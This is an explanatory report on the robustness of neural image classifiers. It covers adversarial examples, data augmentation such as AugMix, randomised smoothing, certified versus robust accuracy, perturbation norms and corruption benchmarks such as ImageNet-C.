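# Perturbing Inputs During Training and at Inference: Robustness and Certification of AI Systems

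## What it means to perturb an input, and when it is done

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or label a photograph with the name of the animal in it. Many classifiers are neural networks. A neural network receives a photograph as a list of numbers, typically three for each pixel. It passes these numbers through a series of layers, which multiply and add them using many adjustable constants called weights. The last layer produces one score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

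Training sets the weights. The developer collects examples with known labels and chooses a loss, a formula whose value is high when the correct class gets a low score. For every weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the full list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step against the gradient, many times over:

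new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss with respect to the weights

Inference is the stage after training, when the network processes new, unlabeled inputs with its weights fixed.

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that should leave the correct output the same. For example, a photograph of a panda should still be labeled "panda" after someone adds slight grain. The change can be random or chosen to cause an error. Researchers study perturbations because a model that handles random changes well can still fail on chosen ones.

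### How a small change flips a prediction

Gradients can be used to attack a network as well as to train it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each number in the input, and moves those numbers in the direction that raises the loss. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. It dates early work on attacks through altered inputs to 1988 and attacks on spam filters to 2004. It credits two groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, with independently finding the gradient method in 2013. Szegedy's group showed that the method worked on deep networks for image recognition and gave the altered inputs their current name, adversarial examples.

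A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line:

altered input = input + ε × sign of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input

Every number in the image moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, this changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, a well-known image network of the time. A person cannot see the difference between the original and altered pictures.

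Their explanation is that many small shifts add up. Suppose a model computes a single weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. If every value shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so with ε = 0.007 and weights of average size 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by only about 0.03. The chosen shifts therefore move the sum nearly 400 times as far, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of input values. Real networks compute more than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make them behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train. On a set of handwritten digits, this kind of network normally had an error rate of about 1%. Their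 attack, with a much larger ε of 0.25, produced an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

Attackers do not need the model's weights. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods that only send queries and read the answers typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers also do not always use gradients. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring.

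The problem has persisted beyond the networks in which it was first found. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from pairs of pictures that look identical to a person but get different labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe resisting such attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem.

### Three uses of perturbed inputs

The people who build and check a system also perturb inputs, for three purposes. These purposes are easy to confuse because the same altered photographs may serve all three.

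In training, the altered copies enter the loss and gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit them. The developer then throws the copies away, and the finished network runs like any other, at the same cost per answer. The usual name is data augmentation when the alterations do not target the current model, and adversarial training when they do. The choice matters: when Goodfellow and colleagues trained on attacked digits, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while two kinds of random noise, limited to the same ε per pixel, left it at 86.2% and 90.4%. (Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data to damage the model, is a separate problem.)

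At inference, the operator leaves the weights unchanged and adds random noise to each incoming input, often to many copies of it, then combines the network's answers. This creates a new function, which can give a different answer from the network alone on the same photograph. Randomised smoothing, the best-developed version, returns the class that wins a vote over the noisy copies. The original network is called the base model, and the voting procedure is the smoothed model. A vote over 1,000 copies requires running the network 1,000 times. Smoothing also usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, according to *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods that come with proofs. In return, the operator may be able to prove that small changes to an input cannot overturn the vote.

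Testing changes neither the weights nor the deployed function. The tester perturbs inputs and records the number of errors. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robustness evaluation presupposes a fully trained system whose performance under normal conditions has already been recorded.

| Use | When | What it changes | Who pays | What claim results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
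| Training | Before release, throughout training | The weights | The developer, in computing time; users too, if ordinary accuracy drops | None on its own: someone must still test the model or prove something about it |
| Inference | Every time the system answers | The deployed function | The operator, in computing time per answer; users, in delay and often in accuracy | With randomised smoothing, a proof for the input at hand; otherwise only what tests support |
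| Testing | Before release, and again in operation | Nothing | Whoever runs the test | A measured error rate under the changes tried, or a statistical bound on it |

Ignoring the third column leads to some common mistakes. "We trained against perturbations of size ε" describes how the model was trained, and the model may still fail at that size. A test of the base model is poor evidence about a smoothed model, since users never use the base model on its own. And if a developer retrains on the inputs that failed a test, the old result applies only to the old weights, and those inputs are no longer a fair test of the new ones.

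### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Suppose a developer has a trained animal classifier and 100 labelled test photographs. The developer chooses a perturbation set, which contains all the changes that the robustness claim will cover. In this example, it contains every change of at most ε to each input value. The developer runs the classifier on the unaltered photographs, then runs an attack that searches the set for a change that causes an error, and finally runs a program that tries to prove that no such change exists. Each photograph ends up in one of four groups.

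| Outcome for the photograph | Number | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any change | 8 | – | – | – |
| Right, but the attack found a change that causes an error | 27 | counts | – | – |
| Right, the attack failed, and no proof | 17 | counts | counts | – |
| Right, with a proof | 48 | counts | counts | counts |
| **Total** | **100** | **92%** | **65%** | **48%** |

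Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share it gets right with a proof that no change in the perturbation set would make the answer wrong.

Certified accuracy cannot exceed robust accuracy here because a proof covers every change in the set, including every change the attack tried. The attack must therefore have failed on all 48 of the proved photographs, and any future attack that stays within the set must fail on them too.

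For the 17 photographs in the third row, the attack failed, but so did the attempt to prove robustness. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, stresses that when an attack fails, the model may be robust at that input or the search may have missed a change that works. The missing proof is just as ambiguous, since a loose proof method can fail on an input that is safe. The true figure therefore lies between 48% and 65%, and the robust accuracy is the upper end of that range. A stronger attack can lower the upper number, and a sharper proof method can raise the lower one.

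The ordering holds for one model, one perturbation set and one list of inputs. It can fail if any of these changes. For example, a smoothed model's certified accuracy may well be higher than the robust accuracy of another network, or of its own base model. Proofs that rest on random sampling, as those for randomised smoothing usually do, are a small exception. Li and colleagues describe such proofs as having a small, pre-set chance, typically 0.1%, of passing an input that is not safe. Over 100 photographs that means at most 0.1 false proofs on average, so an inversion is possible but very unlikely.

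In practice the gap can be wide. Li and colleagues compiled the best published results up to August 2022 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For changes of up to 8/255 per input value, the best certified accuracy was 40.06%, compared with more than 65% under strong attacks and more than 90% on unperturbed images. These three figures come from different models.

Readers need to check how each paper defines its terms. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for easy proofs, notes that research communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. "Robust accuracy" also varies in meaning. Some papers use it for the result of an attack, as this report does, while others use it for the true worst case, which usually can't be computed for a large network.

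### Two meanings of certification

In machine-learning research, a certificate is a mathematical proof about one input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes it as a guarantee that no change to the input within stated limits will alter the predicted class. A program, rather than an institution, produces the proof, and it may fail to produce one.

Under product rules, an organisation carries out certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry that draws on the same standard, defines certification as attestation by a third party. A supplier that vouches for its own product issues a declaration instead. An attestation is a statement that someone has demonstrated that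 the requirements are met, and Gaia-X's *Attestation* adds that this assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee.

"Verification" also has two meanings. ISO/IEC uses it to mean confirming that a claim is true with objective evidence, such as a signed test log, while researchers use it to mean running an algorithm that searches for a proof.

Neither kind of certification implies the other. An assessor could reject a traffic-sign reader that has a proof for every one of 10,000 test photographs, because the proofs concern tiny changes to pixel values and the requirement concerns fog, or because the supplier didn't keep proper records. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) argues that looking at a proof in isolation plays down how information security works in practice, where governance standards call for continuous monitoring of many risks at once. A product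 can also pass its assessment on test results and documents, without any mathematical proof. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but sets no metric or threshold, as Tamponi and colleagues observe.

A proof can still be good evidence in an assessment. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires any robustness assessment to specify what it assesses, which behaviour must hold, to what minimum standard, and under which conditions. A set of proofs specifies the model and the conditions unusually precisely, but people have to decide on other grounds whether 48% is good enough.

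### From proofs about inputs to claims about the future

A certificate is specific to the input it was computed for. *Lipschitz Thinking* calls a model certifiable if a program can take an input and return a radius within which the model's answer cannot change. The proof for one photograph of a panda covers every image within that radius. It usually does not cover a second photograph of the same panda taken a minute later, because the two photographs differ by far more than the radius.

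The 48% in the example represents 48 proofs about pictures the developer already has, but it is only an estimate for tomorrow's pictures. If those come from the same source as the test set, a 95% confidence interval for the share that the model will get right, with a proof available, runs from about 38% to 58%. The same result on a test set of 10,000 would narrow the interval to about 47% to 49%. Neither interval shows which of tomorrow's pictures are safe. If the operator fits a different camera, the estimate is no longer justified, although all 48 proofs remain true.

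An operator can also run the proof program on each new input as it arrives and withhold any answer the program can't prove stable. This helps against attack, but a wrong answer can be provably stable. In the invented test set, the program might well have proved that 3 of the 8 misclassified photographs would keep their wrong label under every allowed change. Certified accuracy excludes those 3 because the test set includes the correct labels. At inference nobody knows the correct label, so the operator can't exclude such answers.

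Some recent work tries to make the statistical claim rigorous. *PROSAC* (2024) argues that the usual routine of training, validating and testing is poorly suited to certification because it often lacks quantified statistical guarantees. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a document, also called a certificate, that bounds the probability of failure across a stated range of operating conditions. This certificate covers a population of inputs and allows some of them to fail if failures are rare enough, whereas a per-input proof rules out any failure within its radius but applies only to that input. The paper limits the certificate to the stated range, so the system needs a separate mechanism to detect inputs outside that range during operation.

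## Specifying what the system must withstand

A certified accuracy of 48% means little without knowing which input perturbations it covers. Before training starts, the developer therefore has to specify the perturbation set, the level of performance the system must maintain within it, and whether the claim is good average performance, a bounded chance of failure, or no failure at all.

The ISO/IEC 24029 standard defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which nobody can test. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adopts that wording for railways, then narrows it to conditions such as lighting and weather. Tamponi and colleagues find a more technical-sounding definition, that small changes in input should cause small changes in output, too vague as well, because it leaves open how small the changes should be and which output is meant.

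### Robustness of what, and to what

Tamponi and colleagues split the specification into two parts. One part, "robustness of what", is the aspect of performance that must stay stable. For a filter that selects videos safe for children, they would protect precision (the share of selected videos that really are safe), even if the filter then drops some harmless ones. The operator of a shoplifting detector may care more about recall, the share of thieves it catches. The choice matters because, if 1% of shoppers steal, a detector that stops flagging anyone in poor light is still 99% accurate.

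"Robustness to what" is the list of changes a system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues name three things that shape it: the use case, the data and the model. In one use case, reading CT scans, a system may have to cope with different scanner models, patient sizes and radiation doses. The data determine what form a change can take, such as blur in an image or a typing error in a text. The model matters because designs have different weak points. For example, batch normalisation, which rescales values between a network's layers, raises accuracy but makes some networks easier to attack.

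However, knowledge of the model should only add to the list of changes to test. A known weakness is a reason to test harder, but a change that users will meet should stay on the list even if the model is known to handle it well.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies that used similar networks to detect disease, to show how much context can change the assessment. One, on kidney cancer in tissue slides, tested six attacks, each at three strengths. The other, on tuberculosis in chest X-rays, trained on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones, without any attacks. The difference reflects what each team chose to study. A hospital buying either system would probably want both kinds of test, since slides also vary between laboratories.

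The specification also has to name what it covers, which may be the network alone or the whole product with its camera and software. Each type of change needs its own entry. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* stresses that evidence about one type does not establish robustness to another.

### Norms and the usual sizes

For small numerical changes, researchers usually define the perturbation set with a norm, a formula that turns a whole list of changes into a single size. If δ is the change, with one entry for each of the n input values, the two common norms are:

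ℓ2 norm of δ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

ℓ∞ norm of δ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

If an input's four values change by 3, −4, 0 and 12, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13, and the ℓ∞ norm is 12.

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and developers divide by 255 before passing it to the network. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets every value change by up to eight brightness steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses this limit for CIFAR-10, along with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it uses an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

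A perturbation can stay within either CIFAR-10 limit, 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, and still exceed the other. Moving all 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Concentrating an ℓ2 change of 0.5 in one value moves it by 127 steps of 1/255, far past the ℓ∞ limit of 8. The same ℓ2 limit also allows less change per value in a larger image. Spread evenly, 0.5 is 2.3 steps per value in a CIFAR-10 image but only a third of a step in a 224 × 224 photograph.

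Croce and colleagues took their limits from earlier work, which chose them so that no allowed change should alter an input's true label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked this assumption against human judgment on a small scale, using CIFAR-10 pictures that an attack limited to 8/255 had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. A contract demanding 95% robust accuracy at this limit would therefore require the model to keep some labels that people would reject.

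Such a change is sometimes visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) scored its 8/255 attacks on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference. They averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for re-saving the image as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. On a minority of images, the change was visible up close.

A developer can ask experts in the field to choose the perturbation size, which is a better basis than convention. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), a small panel of six US election security experts reviewed altered examples and voted on which noise levels counted as imperceptible. They chose an ℓ∞ size of 16/255, twice the usual figure, and an ℓ2 size of 2.

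### Blur, weather and typing errors

Many everyday changes to a picture are large in any norm but trivial to a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift. In an extreme case, if a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, slides sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. The picture looks the same, but the ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1, the maximum. Raising the limit to include this shift would be useless, because a set that allows changes of size 1 contains every possible picture. Conversely, erasing a few important edges can change what a picture shows even though the change is small in the norm.

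It is better to describe these changes by their own settings, such as degrees of rotation, width of blur, number of dead rows in a camera sensor, or number of mistyped characters. It is difficult to decide how far each setting should go.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human eyesight to set the limit on the image changes a system must withstand. They took the 954 entries relevant to single images from a 1,470-entry checklist of computer vision hazards, then picked eight matching alterations, including frost, defocus blur and brightness. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in altered photographs, which showed how much change people tolerate.

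The same increase in brightness can improve a dark photograph and ruin a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure visual change on a scale where 0 means invisible or an improvement, and higher values mean more visible damage. For frost, they require that a model's accuracy not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84, which a tester can check automatically. The scale suits fading, noise and blur but not rotation, and human eyesight is not a useful standard for sensors that people lack, such as radar.

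### Three kinds of claim

After writing down the changes, the developer still has to specify how often the system may fail under them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives the options as formulas. Here, f is the classifier, x an input, y its correct label and ρ a small tolerance.

| Claim | Requirement | What else to specify |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | The probability that f(x + δ) = y under random δ, averaged over inputs, reaches a stated level | The distribution of δ |
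| Bounded failure probability | For a stated share of inputs, the probability that f(x + δ) ≠ y is at most ρ | The distribution of δ, and the confidence required |
| No failure in the set | For a stated share of inputs, f(x + δ) = y for every δ in the set | The exact limits of the set |

Average accuracy doesn't show how failures are distributed across inputs. Suppose model A errs on 1% of the noisy copies of every photograph in a set of 100, while model B errs on all copies of one photograph and on none of the others. Both have an average accuracy of 99%. If the maximum failure rate allowed for each photograph is ρ = 0.1%, A meets the bound on no photographs and B meets it on 99. If ρ = 5%, A meets it on all 100 and B still meets it on 99.

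*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) proposed estimating the failure probability because a failed proof does not distinguish a network with one rare weak spot from one that fails everywhere. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a noise size of 0.1. The network kept 61.65% of its correct answers under uniform noise, where every value in the range is equally likely, but only 44.2% under Gaussian noise. A specification that says only "random noise of size 0.1" therefore lets the supplier choose which distribution to test.

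*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that sampling cannot settle such a claim with certainty either. The specification therefore needs a confidence level as well as ρ, and the two determine how many samples a tester needs.

In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Xingyu Zhao (2025) argues that worst-case claims belong to security and are often unnecessary where nobody is attacking the system. Engineers already manage other safety risks by keeping failures below an accepted rate. An emergency shutdown system, for example, has a permitted probability of failure each time it is called on. This approach seems right for natural disturbances such as fog, but a low failure rate under random noise provides little assurance when someone can profit from an error.

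### A linear example, worked in full

For a linear classifier, the gap between random and chosen changes has an exact formula. The classifier computes w·x + b, a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, and answers, for example, "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" if it is negative. If we scale the weights so that w has length 1, the result is the distance from x to the boundary between the two answers. A cat picture with 3,072 values might lie at distance m = 0.5.

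Now add independent Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to every value. The typical length of the noise is σ√n = 0.25 × 55.4 ≈ 13.9, nearly 28 times the distance to the boundary. Yet only the part that points along w affects the answer. That part, w·δ, has a standard deviation of just 0.25, however many values the picture has. The answer flips when w·δ falls below −0.5, two standard deviations below its mean of zero:

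probability of a flip = Φ(−m/σ) = Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

An attacker can put the entire change along w. The change δ = −0.501 × w has a length of 0.501 and moves the result from 0.5 to −0.001, so the answer becomes "dog" every time. If all the weights are equally large, each value changes by about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps, well within the usual limit of 8/255.

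Suppose the specification demands 95% correct answers under this noise. The cat picture passes with 97.7%. A linear classifier can meet the requirement with a boundary only 0.41 away, even though the noise has length 13.9. A worst-case requirement, in turn, does not cover the noise. The classifier withstands every change shorter than 0.5 but still errs on 2.3% of the noisy copies, because practically all of them lie far outside that radius. The specification therefore has to state the two requirements separately, each with its own perturbation size and required accuracy.

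Real networks follow the linear pattern fairly closely. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found the noise level at which a network erred on 1% of noisy copies of each test picture, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) explains this mathematically by showing that the square-root advantage of chosen changes also holds for any boundary that curves only slightly. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, extend the result to other kinds of noise, but find that the gap in the ℓ∞ norm disappears if a classifier uses only one input value.

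Measuring errors under random noise can't replace running an attack, though. For one panda photograph, Ford and colleagues found that the classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle", and from that rate they predicted that the boundary was 0.246 away. An attack that could target any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of that distance.

### How a vague requirement lets a weak test pass

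A requirement might be worded "the classifier shall be robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value". Zhang and colleagues report results for perturbations of this size on a ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with no robustness measures. Its accuracy on unperturbed images is 94.85%.

| How the tester reads the requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of correct answers kept under uniform random changes | 97.64% |
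| Share of correctly classified pictures on which at most 1% of random changes cause an error | 89.82% |
| Share of all test pictures still right after AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks | 0.0% |

The requirement's wording allows a supplier to test with random noise and truthfully report the first figure. The first two rows also exclude pictures that the network got wrong before any perturbation, and the requirement should also have specified whether to count them.

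A usable specification needs at least two requirements. The first might read, "Under independent uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value, the classifier keeps at least 95% of its correct answers on average." The second might read, "For at least 60% of all test pictures, the classifier is right and no change of up to 8/255 per value makes it wrong." The ResNet-18 meets the first and fails the second completely. AutoAttack could not confirm the second for any network, so a buyer who wants proof has to ask for it in the specification.

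## Training on randomly altered data

Data augmentation means training a system on randomly altered copies of the examples, with their labels unchanged. It takes less compute than any other way of improving the system's average performance under the input changes listed in its specification.

The developer chooses transformations, such as rotation, blur or added noise, and gives each a range of strengths, for example rotations of up to 15 degrees. Each time an image comes up in a training batch, the software randomly picks a transformation and strength for it. Over 100 passes through the data, the network trains on 100 different versions of each image. If each image had only one fixed alteration, the network could memorise the altered images.

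The training label has to remain correct after the input is altered. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, and *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) shows a bird whose class may change when an operation swaps its colours. The simplest check is to have people label a sample of images altered at the strongest setting. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) tests making the label less confident as the transformation gets stronger, an approach based partly on studies of human vision. It finds that this helps less when a developer combines several augmentations.

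Training on stronger alterations sometimes works less well than training on milder ones. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained traffic-sign classifiers on images to which a generative model had added snow or rain. On the heaviest rain in the test set, classifiers trained on moderate rain got 66.1% right, compared with 59.2% for those trained on the heaviest rain. For snow, training on the heaviest level worked better on heavy snow. A developer has to find the right strength by testing different levels on data kept out of training.

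Augmentation adds little computation to training because the network can still make one forward and one backward pass per image, with only the image processing as extra work. Adversarial training needs additional passes for every step of its attack, and according to Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, it increases training time about tenfold.

### Why small noise acts as a penalty on sensitivity

The simplest augmentation adds Gaussian noise to every input value. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that, for small noise, this has the same effect as training on clean data with an extra loss term that penalises the network for being sensitive to its input.

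Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the loss ½(y(x) − t)². Add noise ξ whose entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A Taylor expansion gives

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

Now put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, and so do products of two different entries, while ξᵢ² averages to σ². Up to order σ², that leaves

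average loss ≈ ½(y − t)² + ½σ² Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + ½σ² (y − t) Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ²

The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop's main result is that it drops out at the minimum. A flexible network with plenty of data learns to output the average target for each input, up to an error of order σ². The difference y − t therefore averages to nearly zero, and the last term shrinks to order σ⁴. This leaves the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared gradient of the output with respect to the input, whose weight is set by the noise variance σ².

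For a linear model, y = w·x + b, the penalty is exactly ½σ² times the squared length of w, as in ridge regression. The usual classification loss leads to a similar penalty, with more weight where the output is close to 0 or 1. The equivalence fails when the noise is large, because the terms left out of the expansion then matter. Much of the noise that developers use to prepare models for randomised smoothing is this large.

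### AugMix, step by step

AugMix set the best results on several corruption benchmarks in 2019, and researchers still use it as a baseline. For each training photograph, it works as follows:

1. Build three chains. Each applies one to three operations at random strengths, drawn from a list that includes rotation, translation and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels).
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
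3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and compute m × original + (1 − m) × average.
4. Repeat the first three steps to get a second altered version.
5. Add a term to the loss that grows when the network's predictions for the original and the two altered versions disagree.

Suppose a pixel has brightness 140 and the three chains change it to 100, 200 and 50. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 120. Mixing this with the original pixel, which has weight m = 0.6, gives a final value of 132. Averaging matters because a long chain of operations on its own can produce an image unlike any real photograph.

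The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The software averages the three lists of predicted probabilities, measures how far each list is from that average, and takes the mean of the three distances. This adds substantial computation because the network has to process three images instead of one. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) say the term needs at least three times the memory, and they left it out of their comparison in *PixMix*, a later method that mixes photographs with fractals.

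Most of AugMix's gain comes from the variety that random chains of alterations provide. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured an error rate of 26.9% for a standard network. Random chains alone reduced it to 17.0%, mixing them reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the disagreement term reduced it to 11.2%. Combining AugMix with Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels, raised the error rate to 13.3%.

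Current recipes often use a simpler random step and more varied data. TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength to each image. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combine TrivialAugment with computer-generated images restyled to look like other pictures. The restyling makes the images less realistic by a standard measure but more useful for training. Their method reaches 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes. They also found that some other popular augmentations do not combine well with the restyled images, so a developer can't assume that methods that work well separately will work well together.

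### Corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly.

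Fog is harder than a change in brightness, so the benchmark compares each model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

corruption error = model's error rates summed over five severities ÷ AlexNet's error rates summed over the same severities

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100%, and lower scores are better. A ResNet-50 trained without special measures scored 76.7%. These percentages are ratios rather than error rates, and a model can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNets lost about as much accuracy to corruption as AlexNet did. They therefore also defined a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first.

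Two successors to ImageNet-C use different corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar has 10 chosen to look unlike the original 15, and ImageNet-3DCC has 12 that imitate effects in a three-dimensional scene. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the following figures. Its own method keeps and varies the first-layer filters whose output changes least under corruption.

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar | mCE, ImageNet-3DCC |
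|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 73.2% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 76.2% | 72.8% | 74.8% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 with Mixup | 76.7% | 71.7% | 71.4% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 with TrivialAugment | 76.7% | 70.3% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training recipe | 80.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, modern training recipe | 84.0% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, the same with their method | 82.9% | 50.7% | 50.1% | 51.8% |

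Here AugMix improves the ImageNet-C score by 3.9 points. In the original AugMix paper, the improvement was 12.2 points, from 80.6% to 68.4%. The starting scores also differed for the same kind of network, so it's safer to compare methods within one paper than across papers.

Large pretrained models score far better than anything in the table. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6% for a seven-billion-parameter network that learned from images without labels, with only a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. That was the best result in its comparison, ahead of PEcore (22.7%) and SigLIP 2 (30.0%), two large models that learned from images and text.

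Researchers have also applied the measure to models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 corruptions and replaces AlexNet with another reference model. The best model on the MMBench question set had 62.9% of the reference model's error. A different model was best on the MMMU-Pro set, at 85.0%.

### Gains depend on resemblance

A network that scores well on a benchmark may still do poorly on a corruption that the benchmark leaves out. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), networks trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, even though the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better on uniform noise.

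Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much it matters that training augmentations resemble the test corruptions. They combined nine simple transformations into 512 augmentation schemes and trained a network with each. Then they used another network's internal features to measure how close each scheme's nearest sample came to each test corruption. For 12 of 15 corruptions, closer schemes tended to give lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6. Only a small fraction of the training images had to resemble a corruption for the error on it to fall.

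This probably explains part of AugMix's success. AugMix excludes every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including all blurs, yet it cut the corruption error from 84% to 66% for motion blur and only from 65% to 58% for brightness. Mintun and colleagues point out that averaging shifted copies of a photograph produces something very like motion blur. Excluding the test corruptions by name is therefore not enough for a fair test.

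A tester can train a second model without the suspect augmentations. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) does this for a system that must handle changes in zoom and brightness. The model trained with all the augmentations performs better on clean images, but the paper bases its robustness conclusions on the model trained without either change.

Mintun and colleagues created ImageNet-C-bar to test the same concern, and found that augmentations designed for robustness did markedly worse on it. The newer figures in the table are more mixed. TrivialAugment fits the pattern, improving the ImageNet-C score by 6.4 points and the ImageNet-C-bar score by 3.9, but AugMix improves ImageNet-C by 3.9 points and ImageNet-C-bar by 4.6. Adding Yang and colleagues' method to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score by another 4.7 points but made the ImageNet-C-bar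 score 0.6 points worse.

Augmentation can also reduce accuracy. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tested traffic-sign classifiers on images with the heaviest rain and measured 57.9% accuracy without augmentation and 29.7% with AugMix. They used a small network and left out AugMix's disagreement term, so the result doesn't establish how AugMix performs in general. But it shows that a method with good benchmark scores can be worse than no augmentation for a particular product.

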